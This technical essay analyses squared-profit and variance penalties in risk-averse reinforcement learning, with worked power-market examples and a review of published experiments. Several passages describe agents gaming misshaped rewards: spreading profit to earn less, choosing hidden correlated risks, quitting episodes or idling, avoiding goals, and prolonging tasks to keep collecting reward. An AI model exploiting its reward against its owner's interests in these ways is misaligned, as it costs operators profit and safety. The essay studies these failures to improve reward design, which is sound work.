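An agent that can stand idle would refuse both gambles, since doing nothing scores zero. But policies that an agent might adopt can also score the same when only one of them risks a loss. Suppose an agent promises to deliver power at a fixed price even during shortages. It earns $20 in 99% of hours and loses $200 in the remaining 1%. Reflecting these profits around their average gives a policy that earns $15.60 in 99% of hours and $235.60 in the other 1%, so it never loses money. Both policies average $17.80 and score 13.82. If the first policy earned ten cents more in ordinary hours, the agent would choose it over the reflected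 one.

The equal scores and Pratt and Arrow's objection both arise because the third derivative of ax − bx² is zero. For an investor to become less risk-averse as wealth rises, the third derivative of the utility function has to be positive, which also makes the investor favour rare gains over rare losses. *Elementary proof that mean–variance implies quadratic utility* (2011) shows that only quadratic utility fully justifies choosing by mean and variance alone, so no other utility function can avoid the problem while relying only on those two numbers. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces the remaining drawbacks of its own variance penalty to the equal treatment of good and bad deviations, and offers a version that is milder on large windfalls.

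An agent that can choose among many trades may come to prefer those that risk rare, large losses. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, a 2002 working paper by William Goetzmann and three co-authors, identifies the pattern of returns that gives the highest Sharpe ratio when a fund manager can trade options freely. This pattern has a cut-off right tail and a fat left tail, meaning the manager gives up large gains and accepts rare large losses. Selling options produces it. The manager earns regular, modest profits from the fees, but gives up large gains to buyers of call options and occasionally takes on large losses from buyers of put options.

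The finding carries over to the squared profit penalty because an agent that can choose the size of its trades freely ranks them by Sharpe ratio. But selling insurance against disasters raises the Sharpe ratio only if buyers pay enough above the average loss, and the agent must have such a trade available. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007), a follow-up by Goetzmann and colleagues, found that a measure that resists this kind of gaming exists under certain conditions. It resembles the average of a power utility, a function that keeps rising however large the gain.

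### Keeping profits below the peak

Defenders of quadratic utility can answer much of this by restricting all payoffs to the range where the utility increases, as Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat did in 1972. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) discusses this answer in connection with a paradox of the economist Karl Borch, who argued that no rational person can choose by mean and variance alone. Under r(x), for example, a coin flip between nothing and $80 scores 24, and so does a flip between nothing and $120, although the second is never worse and is better half the time.

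If every profit the agent can reach lies below the peak, the agent has no reason to waste or hide profit, or to accept extra risk for a lower average. If profits stay well below the peak, the agent's risk aversion also grows only slightly as profit rises. It increases by 11% between zero profit and a tenth of the peak.

The penalty can still discourage jackpots with a peak this high. Lowering b from 0.005 to 0.001 moves the peak to $500. The certain $40 then scores 38.4 and the 10% chance of $500 scores 25, so the agent still takes the $40. A guaranteed $500, which scored very badly before, is now the best outcome. The agent prefers the $40 to the gamble for any peak up to about $1,170.

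If profits always lie between zero and the peak, the penalty can make an agent only so cautious, because it reduces each profit by at most half. The agent will therefore accept any gamble without possible losses whose average is at least twice the sure alternative. Many owners would be happy with that, but a designer who wants stronger caution has to let some reachable profits lie above the peak, which brings back the failures described above. If all profits are below a tenth of the peak, the penalty reduces any gain by at most 5% and hardly affects the choice between gambles without possible losses.

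The designer also has to know how large profits can get, because the reward may peak at a profit not far above the expected one. According to the 1974 note, Ronald Wippern estimated that additional returns could start to reduce stock market investors' utility as little as 1.3 standard deviations above the expected return. If returns followed a bell curve, about one in ten would lie beyond that point. The power-market agent of Chen and colleagues is a more extreme case. If profit is measured in dollars, its published reward peaks at a profit of two dollars an hour.

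Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, argues that mean and variance give a good approximation for many kinds of risk-averse investor, and calls it a common mistake to think that the approach assumes quadratic utility or bell-curve returns. This defends Markowitz's own procedure better than it defends the squared profit penalty, because his investor looks at the efficient portfolios before picking one and can reject any that takes too much risk or earns too little. In reinforcement learning, the designer makes that choice by setting b, before anyone has seen the options.

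Even when all profits stay below the peak, the penalty can fail to distinguish a policy with occasional large gains from one with occasional large losses. With the peak at $500, every profit in the shortage contract example is in the range where reward increases with profit. The policy that loses $200 in one hour out of a hundred still gets the same score as the policy that never loses money, now 17.0. The two policies have the same mean and variance of profit, and any two such policies score the same whatever the values of a and b. Keeping profits below the peak also doesn't limit losses, because a loss of any size is below the peak.

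## What changes when the penalty is applied at every step

A training algorithm adds up rewards over a whole episode, so it matters where the designer puts the square. The reward r(x) squares the profit of each step, and the algorithm adds up the results. Kato and colleagues mainly square the return of the whole episode instead. For two steps with profits x₁ and x₂,

(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂

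A per-step penalty leaves out the last term. When both steps make money or both lose money, that term is positive, so the per-step penalty is smaller than a penalty on the total. When one step makes money and the other loses it, the term is negative, and the per-step penalty is larger. The table shows this for r(x) = x − 0.005x², without discounting.

| Profits | Total | Sum of per-step penalties | Penalty on the total |
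|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in one step | $100 | 50 | 50 |
| $10 in each of 10 steps | $100 | 5 | 50 |
| $1 in each of 100 steps | $100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| $100, then −$100 | $0 | 100 | 0 |

### Spreading gains out

A $100 profit incurs a hundredth of the penalty if it arrives evenly over a hundred steps instead of all in one. An agent that can choose when to take its profit will therefore spread it out, even if that means earning less. About $51 spread evenly over ten steps scores as well as $100 in one step.

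Suppose a battery holds power that would earn $100 if the agent sold it all during this hour's price spike, or $6 an hour if the agent sold it evenly over the next ten hours. If the penalty is 0.005 times the square of each hour's profit, selling everything in the spike scores 50, while selling it all later scores 58.2. The best plan sells about 42% in the spike and the rest later. It earns about $77, which is $23 less than the owner would get from selling everything in the spike, because the agent avoids a large profit that carried no risk.

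The length of a step also changes how risk-averse the agent is. With hourly steps, a plant that steadily earns $120 an hour incurs a penalty of 72 an hour. With five-minute steps, it earns $10 a step, and the twelve penalties add up to 6 an hour. The penalized reward still peaks at a profit of $100 a step, so the agent's target rises from $100 to $1,200 an hour.

Multiplying b by 12 would restore the old target and the old penalty on steady profit. But it would also multiply the penalty on independent random noise by 12, even though shortening the steps had left that penalty unchanged. A designer who shortens the steps therefore can't preserve the agent's preferences just by adjusting b.

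### Small bets that all go the same way

Suppose an agent signs a contract under which it wins or loses $1 at each of 100 steps. The squared profit at each step is 1 either way, so the penalties always add up to 0.5. If a separate coin flip decides each step, the total profit has a variance of 100 and is usually within $20 of zero. If one flip decides all the steps, the agent either makes or loses $100, and the variance is 10,000. A penalty on the total profit would average 0.5 in the first case and 50 in the second, but the per-step penalty is the same in both.

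A long run of small, correlated bets can therefore carry a large risk while incurring almost no penalty. Such bets arise whenever many decisions rest on one assumption, for example if an agent sells power in advance every hour for a month because it expects mild weather. If correlated bets paid a cent more per step than independent ones, the agent would choose them. The penalty also gives the agent no reason to cut back as losses mount, because each step's penalty doesn't depend on earlier steps.

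Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) likewise note in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* that per-step reward variance omits correlations between rewards at different times.

### Why designers still penalise each step

The main attraction of a per-step penalty is that the shaped reward depends only on the current step's profit, so any standard algorithm can train on it without changes. With a penalty on total profit, the best action also depends on how much the agent has already earned.

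*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a small example. A coin flip gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. If the agent remembers the flip, it can choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, and always finish with a total of 1. Without that memory, it can't remove the variance once it has accepted the flip. The example also shows a drawback of penalising the total, since the agent turns down a reward of 1 because the flip already gave it 1. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that after unexpectedly large early gains, such an agent may seek losses. A per-step penalty creates no such incentive, because the penalty at each step doesn't depend on earlier rewards.

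Designers can supply the missing memory by adding the running total to the state and giving the whole reward at the end of the episode. *Algorithms for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Bisi, 2022) tested this approach with four standard algorithms. On a simple task of moving a point to a target, the approach slowed learning slightly but did not seem to affect the final result.

Penalising the variance of the total also has the double sampling problem, because an unbiased training signal for the squared mean needs two independent sets of runs. The bias from using a single set is often small. Squaring the average of 100 independent runs overstates the squared mean by only 1% of the variance, on average. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, say that double sampling is not an obstacle when the algorithm can sample many episodes. Per-step variance has the same problem.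 Bisi and colleagues need three sets of runs for an unbiased estimate of it, although the error from using one set shrinks as the set grows.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given mean while keeping the variance of the total below a given limit. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof uses the old puzzle of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. In their task, half of all episodes end immediately with a total of zero. In the other half, the agent adds or subtracts each number in the list. The variance is zero only if these episodes also total zero, so finding a policy with zero variance means solving the puzzle.

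The result concerns the worst case, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms that work when the rewards are small whole numbers. Squaring the total without subtracting the mean doesn't remove the difficulty, because hitting a target total exactly can require solving a similar puzzle. A per-step penalty makes Mannor and Tsitsiklis's task trivial, because the penalty is the same whether the agent adds or subtracts a number, so it adds every time.

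In practice, noise may be a bigger obstacle than worst-case hardness. Zhang and colleagues tested three methods that penalise the variance of the total return on eight simulated robot tasks. Even with extensive tuning, the methods learned almost nothing, except for one that did reasonably well on one task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that squaring the whole return makes the training signal too noisy. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways to penalise the spread of returns and also found that those based on variance made training unstable.

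Zhang and colleagues' own per-step method, which updates its estimate of the mean during training, did much better. Compared with an agent trained without a penalty, it reduced the variance of episode totals by 41% to 98% on six of the eight tasks and left it unchanged on the other two. The average return fell by roughly half on three of those six tasks and barely changed on the other three.

Penalties on the total can work on such tasks too. Bisi trained simulated walking and hopping robots with the running total in the state, and they learned steadily, with lower variance but also lower average returns. The earlier failures therefore seem partly due to the particular algorithms, and the main advantage of per-step penalties is that they are easier to use.

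### How per-step variance limits the variance of the return

Reducing per-step variance does put a ceiling on the variance of the whole return. Bisi and colleagues proved that, for a task with discounted rewards,

variance of the return ≤ per-step reward variance / (1 − γ)²

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the second moment of the return is at most the second moment of the per-step reward divided by (1 − γ)². The square of the mean return equals the square of the mean reward divided by (1 − γ)². Subtracting this equality from the inequality gives the bound on variance.

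With γ = 0.99, the divisor is 0.0001, so the ceiling is 10,000 times the per-step variance. If each step's profit has a standard deviation of $10, the return can have a standard deviation of up to $1,000. It reaches that figure if a single coin flip decides whether all steps earn $10 or all lose $10. If the steps are independent, the standard deviation is only about $71, and the variance is about 1/199 of the ceiling. If profits rise and fall on a fixed schedule, the return has no variance, but the ceiling is still above zero.

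Lowering the upper bound on the return's variance also doesn't guarantee a steadier return. Suppose an agent replaces independent bets of $10 with bets of $9 that all depend on one coin flip. The per-step variance falls from 100 to 81, but the variance of the return rises from about 5,000 to 810,000.

The bound uses variance around the mean, whereas the squared profit penalty uses raw squared profit, whose average is the second moment. The second moment is never smaller than the variance, so substituting it keeps the bound valid, but the bound can then be too loose to be useful. If an agent is guaranteed $10 at every step, for example, the bound on the return's standard deviation is $1,000, even though the actual standard deviation is zero.

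In a simulated portfolio task, Bisi and colleagues found that penalizing per-step variance gave almost the same trade-offs between average return and return variance as penalizing return variance directly. Results may differ in other tasks, depending on how strongly profits at different steps are correlated.

### Whether temporary losses count as risk

Bisi and colleagues also consider per-step variance useful in itself. They argue that many investors evaluate results often and that a bank has to monitor its positions every day. The variance of the final total can fail to reflect large losses along the way.

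Their example is a choice between two deterministic reward sequences. One loses 1 and then regains it, while the other loses 10 and then regains it plus a tiny bonus, with the regained amounts adjusted for discounting. The return has no variance in either case, so an agent with a mean-variance objective for the whole return always chooses the larger swing to get the bonus. If the objective uses per-step variance instead, the agent may prefer the smaller swing.

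Luo, Liu and colleagues object that per-step variance can be positive even when the return carries no risk. This happens whenever every reward is certain but the rewards are not all equal. They also demonstrate in a maze that raising the reward of one particular step by a fixed amount can change which policy the per-step objective favours, even though the variance of the return stays the same.

The right measure depends on whether a temporary loss can hurt the owner. A trading firm that is short of cash may not survive long enough to recover a loss of 10, whereas a solar farm is in no danger from earning money only by day. Even for the trading firm, squared profit is a crude measure of short-term risk, because it penalizes regaining 10 as much as losing it.

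### When stopping early pays

If the average shaped reward per step is negative, each further step lowers the agent's expected score. Under r(x), this happens when the second moment of profit is more than 200 times the mean. For example, if a plant's hourly profit has a mean of $20 and a standard deviation of $80, its second moment is 6,800. The average reward is then 20 − 34 = −14 an hour, or −336 a day.

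An agent that can end the episode at the start of the day will do so, because stopping scores zero and running the plant scores about −336. The owner then misses out on an average of $480 in profit. The agent would even pay up to about $178 to stop, since a single loss of that size also scores about −336. If b were below about 0.0029 instead of 0.005, running the plant would score above zero and the agent would keep it going.

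Stopping scores zero because standard algorithms count no rewards after an episode ends. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on agile driving, describes this in Q-learning, a common training method. Q-learning normally values an action by its immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the best future rewards. When a collision ends the episode, the algorithm counts only the immediate reward. If the future rewards would have been negative, it could value a collision above continuing to drive.

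Constants in the reward matter when the agent can choose how long an episode lasts. In target form, the reward for a profit of x dollars is r(x) = 50 − 0.005(x − 100)². If episodes have a fixed length, a designer can drop the 50 without changing the best policy. If the agent can stop at any time, dropping the 50 makes every reward negative except at a profit of exactly $100, where it is zero, so the agent can never do better than to stop immediately.

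Researchers have documented this incentive elsewhere. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows in theory that an agent seeks its own termination if its rewards are negative and avoids it if they are positive. Similar behaviour appears in imitation learning, where an agent learns a reward function from demonstrations. In experiments reported in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with positive rewards avoided finishing their tasks so that they could keep collecting rewards. With negative rewards, agents in the simpler environments learned to finish even without demonstrations, because finishing ended the episode. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this bias with two tasks that the agent can end early, one worth +1 per step and the other −1.

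None of these cases involves a squared profit penalty. The closest evidence on inaction comes from a maze experiment by Luo, Liu and colleagues, in which a reward with a squared term kept agents from reaching the goal. Bisi observed that agents trained with various risk penalties tended to explore too little and sometimes settled on poor policies.

Fixing the length of every episode would stop an agent from quitting early, but might not make it run the plant. An idle agent earns no profit and also scores zero, so an agent that is free to do nothing can avoid the negative rewards without ending the episode.

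## How the scale of rewards affects training

Changing the units of profit alone can make the shaped reward negative. The reward r(x) = x − 0.005x², where x is profit, peaks at x = 100, which is $100 if the program records profit in dollars but only $1 if it records profit in cents. An hourly profit of $40 gives a reward of 32 when recorded in dollars and −76,000 when recorded in cents.

| Unit of x | x | Shaped reward | Peak profit |
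|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of dollars | 0.04 | 0.039992 | $100,000 |
| Dollars | 40 | 32 | $100 |
| Cents | 4,000 | −76,000 | $1 |

The penalty removes only 0.02% of the profit when profit is measured in thousands of dollars, so the agent is practically risk-neutral. If profit is measured in cents with the same penalty coefficient, an agent gets a higher reward for standing idle than for earning more than $2 an hour.

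### Scaling before and after the square

Multiplying profit by c turns ax − bx² into

acx − bc²x²

Multiplying profit by c multiplies the linear term of the reward by c and the squared term by c². In the original units, the peak moves from a/(2b) to a/(2bc). The right value of b therefore depends on the unit of profit. A designer who switches from dollars to cents has to divide b by 100, for example from 0.005 to 0.00005, to keep the agent's preferences the same.

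Multiplying the finished reward by a positive number k is harmless by comparison. It gives k(ax − bx²), which peaks at the same profit and leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged.

Luo and colleagues note in their 2025 comparison of risk measures that squaring enlarges differences greater than 1 and shrinks smaller ones. Whether a difference is greater than 1 depends on the unit. For example, squaring a 50-cent difference gives 0.25 if it is measured in dollars and 2,500 if it is measured in cents.

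Programmers often rescale rewards to help a neural network learn, so it matters whether they rescale before or after squaring. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent adjusts the settings of a search algorithm while it runs. Dividing the reward by the size of the problem helped one training algorithm considerably but made almost no difference to PPO. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing reward scaling lowered the average score on a pole-swinging task with rare rewards from 848 to 715, though with wide uncertainty, and hardly affected several other tasks. Rescaling did not change the goal of any of these tasks because none involves a squared penalty. When there is such a penalty, rescaling before squaring changes the goal.

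Automatic rescaling can change which profit earns the highest reward without anyone noticing. Suppose a program computes the reward as x − 0.5x², where x is the hourly profit divided by the standard deviation of recent profits. The reward is highest when the profit equals one standard deviation. If a plant averages $100 an hour with a standard deviation of $20, the reward peaks at a profit of $20, and a $100 profit earns −7.5. If the agent then learns to make profits steadier and halves the standard deviation, the peak falls to $10 and the reward for the same $100 profit drops to −40.

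### When profits grow

A coefficient that suits one year's profits can fail the next year for the same reason. Suppose an agent chooses between guaranteed profits of $30 and $60 an hour, and its reward peaks at $100. The rewards are 25.5 and 42, so it takes the $60. If prices then triple and the options become $90 and $180, the rewards are 49.5 and 18, and an agent that trains on the new data learns to take the $90. Giving the agent control of two more identical plants would have the same effect if the reward depends on the combined profit of all three.

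Restoring the mean fixes this example, but a variance penalty still depends on the scale of the rewards. Luo and colleagues point out that multiplying rewards by c multiplies their mean by c and their variance by c². Suppose the score is m − 0.01V, where m is the mean and V is the variance. A gamble with a mean of $12 and a standard deviation of $10 scores 11, which is higher than the 10 scored by a guaranteed $10. If all the rewards are tripled, the gamble scores 36 − 9 = 27, which is lower than the 30 scored by a guaranteed $30. Luo and colleagues conclude that making the rewards smaller is not a solution to unstable training with a variance penalty, since it may change which policy is best.

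Greater caution at higher stakes is sometimes right. A company with $1,000 in the bank has good reason to refuse a bet whose losses it couldn't cover, even if it would accept the same bet for pennies. If the company has grown along with its profits, or only the price level has changed, that reason for extra caution doesn't apply. The designer can avoid the extra caution by setting the peak as a multiple of some measure of the company's size and recalculating b before each round of training.

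### Large penalties and noisy updates

Even with a sensible peak, an occasional very large profit can disturb training. Suppose profit is $40 in 99% of hours and $1,000 in the other 1%, and the algorithm uses a batch of 100 hours for each update. The average penalty is 8 if the batch contains no $1,000 hour, 58 if it contains one, and 108 if it contains two. About 37% of batches contain none and another 37% contain exactly one, so the average penalty varies widely between batches even when the policy is the same. The typical error in a batch's average profit is about 19% of the true value, but for average squared profit it is 86%.

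Many training algorithms adjust the policy in proportion to an action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the algorithm expected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that very large advantages can make an update too aggressive, while tiny ones can make it vanish. A common remedy is advantage normalization:

normalized advantage = (advantage − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation + ε)

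where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. This happens after the program has applied the penalty, so it doesn't move the peak profit. It does change the direction of the update somewhat, and the batch statistics are themselves noisy when batches are small.

Normalization also can't restore the differences between ordinary rewards when a rare extreme reward inflates the standard deviation. In a batch where half the hours earn $20 and half earn $60, with each hour's reward treated as a separate result, the shaped rewards are 18 and 42, which are two standard deviations apart. Replacing one hour in a hundred with a $1,000 hour, whose shaped reward is −4,000, shrinks the gap between the ordinary hours to 0.06 standard deviations. The agent then learns very little from that batch about how to earn $60 instead of $20. Training on plain profit has the same problem, but the gap shrinks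 less, from 2 to about 0.4.

The opposite problem can arise close to the peak, where the reward is nearly flat. Profits of $90, $100 and $110 earn rewards of 49.5, 50 and 49.5. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, found that when rewards are almost identical, dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes the updates too large. Training was more stable without the division. If an agent's profits cluster around the peak, the division could likewise turn half-point differences in reward into full-sized updates.

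### Goals that turn into punishments

Large squared terms harm training most in tasks with one big reward at the end. With a penalty coefficient of λ = 0.1, a goal reward of 20 becomes 20 − 0.1 × 400 = −20 before any correction for the mean. Any single reward above 1/λ, here 10, becomes negative.

A penalty on the true variance of the return can also discourage an agent from reaching a goal, but only while it is still learning. Suppose an episode pays R if the agent succeeds, which happens with probability p, and nothing otherwise. The mean is pR and the variance is R²p(1 − p). A small rise in p therefore changes the mean-variance score at the rate

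R − λR²(1 − 2p)

Suppose an agent earns a reward of R with probability p and nothing otherwise, and its score is its average reward minus λ times the variance of the reward. With R = 20 and λ = 0.1, raising p lowers the score whenever p is below 25%. An agent that succeeds one time in ten would raise its score by succeeding less often, even though an agent that always succeeds gets the highest score, 20. Doubling R to 40 raises the threshold to 37.5%. Under the plain squared penalty there is no threshold, because with R = 20 each success scores −20 however often the agent succeeds.

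In 2023, Luo and colleagues tested four risk-averse methods on tasks of this type. Three penalised the variance of the total return. The fourth was mean-variance policy iteration, whose reward is the plain squared penalty plus a correction for the mean. They compared these with their own method, which replaces variance with Gini deviation, another measure of spread. Each learning curve averages 10 training runs with different random seeds.

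### The maze

The first task was the maze mentioned earlier, on a six-by-six grid. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that one square on the shortest route gives −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. The average reward for that square is also −1, so an agent that ignores risk takes the shortest route, while a risk-averse agent should take a slightly longer one that avoids the square. Episodes last at most 100 moves.

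Luo and colleagues first set the reward for reaching the goal to 20, then raised it to 40. The safe route involves no randomness with either reward, so an agent that takes it to avoid risk has no reason to switch routes.

With a goal reward of 20, one of the three total-return methods, which used separate sets of runs to avoid the double sampling problem, did well. Another found the safe route much less often than the Gini method, and the third never reached the goal. With a goal reward of 40, the first method did not reach the goal either. Mean-variance policy iteration found the safe route at 20 but failed at 40. The Gini method learned the safe route with both rewards.

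Luo and colleagues work through the arithmetic for mean-variance policy iteration, with λ = 0.2. At the start of training, the agent wanders for the full 100 moves and its estimated average reward, y, is about −0.095. A goal reward of 20 then becomes

20 − 0.2 × 20² + 2 × 0.2 × 20 × (−0.095) ≈ −60.7

Walking to the goal by the safe route scores about −70 in total, while wandering until time runs out scores about −95. The agent still goes to the goal, but only because arriving there puts an end to the cost of moving. When the goal reward is 40, it becomes −281.5, and wandering is better. (This arithmetic leaves the cost of an ordinary move at 1, although the modified reward raises it to about 1.16. Including that change does not alter either ranking.)

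The mean correction has little effect in this maze, so the result is close to a direct test of the plain squared penalty. Without the correction, the two goal rewards would be −60 and −280. The correction also wouldn't help an agent that already knew the safe route to a goal of 40 and always took it. For that agent, y is only about 0.03, because the discounted average includes the endless zero rewards after the episode, so the correction adds less than half a point to the goal's reward. The agent would learn to avoid the goal, so the failure comes from the objective as well as from poor exploration.

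Luo and colleagues tried λ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, but a smaller penalty would have worked. By the same arithmetic, when λ = 0.07, a goal of 40 is worth reaching and the penalty for the uncertain square is large enough that the safe route scores best. The experiment therefore shows that doubling one certain reward can make a coefficient that worked before fail, not that squared penalties can't solve the maze.

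### Landing a spacecraft

In LunarLander, a standard test task, the agent steers a small spacecraft to the ground and earns 100 points for coming to rest. Luo and colleagues added a random bonus or loss, with mean zero and standard deviation 90, for landing on the right half of the ground, so a risk-averse agent should land on the left.

None of the variance-based methods learned to land reliably. One that penalised total-return variance began to land midway through training, then lost the ability. The Gini method earned about as much as an agent trained without a risk penalty, and it landed on the left more often than that agent did.

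Mean-variance policy iteration again used λ = 0.2, the smallest of the three values tried. Before the mean correction, a successful landing on the left is worth 100 − 0.2 × 10,000 = −1,900, so unsurprisingly the agent avoided the ground. With x − 0.005x², a left landing would earn 50, and a right landing would average 9.5 if the random amount arrives in the same step as the 100 points. A squared penalty could therefore express the intended preference in this task too, but only with a coefficient far below the values tried.

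### Noise that depends on place or distance

Luo and colleagues also used three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One robot balances a pole on a cart, another runs on two legs and the third swims. In each task, noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 was added to the reward for every step the robot spent in a certain region. Mean-variance policy iteration learned to avoid the region in all three tasks. A per-step penalty suits this kind of risk well because the agent can reduce the penalty immediately by leaving the noisy region.

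In two further tasks, the noise shrank as the running or swimming robot moved forward. The robot could earn the most with the least risk by going as far as possible and accepting noisy rewards early on. Only robots trained with the Gini method showed a clear tendency to do this. Mean-variance policy iteration may have failed because the noise applied only ahead of the zero mark, close to where the robots start, so a robot could also avoid it by not moving forward.

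These tasks favour the Gini method in one respect, because Luo and colleagues designed them to expose weaknesses they had already identified in variance penalties. They also left out other MuJoCo robots, on which even ordinary training failed once they added similar noise. A drawback of their method is that it needs several complete episodes for every update.

### Where variance penalties trained well

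Zhang and colleagues had reported much better results for mean-variance policy iteration on the eight simulated robot tasks mentioned earlier, which also ran in MuJoCo. They added a small random disturbance to every action, trained each agent for a million steps, and tested it for 100 episodes, with 10 independent runs per setting. They compared their method with TD3, a standard training algorithm for robot control that they also used inside the method.

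The table gives the change in the mean and variance of the episode return relative to plain TD3, for three values of λ.

| Task | λ = 0.5: mean / variance | λ = 1: mean / variance | λ = 2: mean / variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Double pendulum | +9% / −4% | +1% / −41% | −31% / −77% |
| HalfCheetah | −40% / −96% | −44% / −98% | −66% / −95% |
| Walker | −37% / −80% | −55% / −88% | −65% / −91% |
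| Swimmer | −3% / −69% | −2% / −53% | −7% / −13% |
| Hopper | +27% / −93% | −3% / −71% | −18% / −89% |
| Reacher | −5% / +35% | −1% / 0% | +1% / +1% |
| Ant | −41% / −80% | −53% / −96% | −63% / −97% |

The agents kept learning as λ quadrupled, so variance penalties are not always as fragile as in the maze. But the reduction in variance from a larger λ often did not justify the lost return. On HalfCheetah, the running robot, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 lowered average return by another 26 percentage points without reducing the variance further.

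Zhang and colleagues report that with λ = 1 their method beat TD3 on six of the eight tasks, as measured by mean return minus the variance of the return. The scale of rewards affects this measure too. Returns on some tasks run to thousands of points, which makes the variance so large that the mean barely affects the score. On five of the six tasks, the percentage improvement in the score is within one percentage point of the percentage reduction in variance. The Sharpe ratio is more informative because it doesn't depend on units, and it also rose on six tasks, by 30% to 285%.

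The training algorithm also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues used PPO with the same corrected reward, the variance of the return was lower than plain TD3's on only three of the eight tasks.

These successes are weaker evidence about the plain squared penalty than the maze is. On the pole-balancing task, the agent earns 1 point per step until the pole falls. With λ = 1, the plain penalty would reduce this to 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent would have no reason to balance the pole. With λ = 2, each step would be worth −1, and the agent would do best to drop the pole at once. The mean correction prevents this, because y is 1 from the start and each step is worth 2 with λ = 1. The correction works well when similar rewards arrive at every step, as they do for a steadily running robot, but does almost nothing when one large reward arrives at the end.

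### Capping the penalty

Capping a penalty is another way to prevent it from overwhelming the reward. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates risk from how much the agent's value estimates fluctuate during training. The agent subtracts β times this risk estimate from the value of its next state, up to a limit set as a fraction of the average size of the current value estimates. If all rewards become ten times larger, the limit grows with them.

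A test of the method used a 12-by-12 grid with a goal worth 50 points and a central area where rewards are noisy but have the same average as elsewhere. Across 10 seeds, the variance of the return fell 83%, from about 3,000 to about 500, while the average return stayed roughly the same. The method does not square the goal reward, so reaching the goal remains worthwhile.

The second test used a simulation of a factory that makes superconducting wire. Panda and colleagues built the simulation by fitting a model to 58,240 sensor measurements. They trained agents in it to keep the critical current, the most current the wire can carry without resistance, high and steady. The table shows some of their results.

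| β | Average current | Standard deviation of current late in the run | Standard deviation of episode return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 A | 55.4 A | 6.78 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 A | 14.1 A | 2.52 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 A | 9.6 A | 2.52 |
| 1 | 329.3 A | 21.3 A | 4.16 |

The paper highlights β = 0.01, which reduced the two measures of variability by 74% and 63% but also lowered the average current by 6.3%. In its own results, β = 0.1 was at least as good on every measure shown. With β = 1, results became less steady again, which the paper attributes to the penalty dominating the reward.

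Panda and colleagues designed the simulation so that noise increased near the limits of the controls and after abrupt adjustments. Their result shows that the method can find and avoid this kind of noise in a simulation, but they did not test it on a working production line. The result also depended on how far each action moved the controls. When they increased that distance by a third, the best reduction in the standard deviation of the return fell from 63% to 13%.

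Even when the risk estimates are capped, the same β doesn't represent the same aversion to risk in every method, because the estimates differ in size. Panda and colleagues tuned β separately for each method for this reason. They also report that the estimates stay well below the cap once training settles down. The cap therefore protects early learning, but the final policy still depends on a penalty whose size changes with the units of reward.

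### The cost to exploration

An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn which ones are good, and risk aversion can discourage it from doing so. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in an earlier version of the guarded maze. On the short route, the agent occasionally meets a guard and incurs a large cost, while the long route is safe. Under some conditions, the risk-averse agent took neither route, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long one and never gained enough experience to correct the mistake. That agent had a limit on risky costs rather than a squared penalty.

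Training that deliberately favours risk gives indirect evidence on the same point. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace average reward with

(1/β) log E[exp(βr)]

For β close to zero, the objective is the ordinary average reward. As β grows, the objective approaches the highest reward the policy can obtain, so rare successes count for more. Negative values of β would make the objective risk-averse.

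In Jiang and colleagues' simplest test, an agent chooses among 100 actions with fixed rewards. The best action has a reward of 1.0, but the agent starts out strongly favouring another part of the range, where the best reward is 0.6. Ordinary training got stuck at 0.6, while agents with β of at least 4 reached 1.0. They also prove that an ordinary update can make the best action less likely when some other action is better than average. With a large enough β, the update always makes the best action more likely, though beyond some point a larger β slows progress.

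A squared penalty would hinder the agent in this test. Replacing each reward x with x − 0.5x² changes the two rewards from 1 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.42, so the best action's lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.08. If the coefficient were above 0.625, the action with the original reward of 0.6 would score higher.

Jiang and colleagues then trained five language models on mathematics problems. They modified GRPO, a standard method that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is about 0.94 under the ordinary objective and 2.14 with β = 2, so the model learns more from a rare success on a hard problem.

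Across six sets of test problems, the chance of finding at least one correct answer in 32 attempts was about 4 percentage points higher on average than with GRPO. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same or improved. In one model examined more closely, 8% of the problems that were never solved with GRPO became solvable at least some of the time, nearly three times the share that went from solvable to never solved.

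 For two of the five models, though, the version from before this training still did better when allowed a very large number of attempts.

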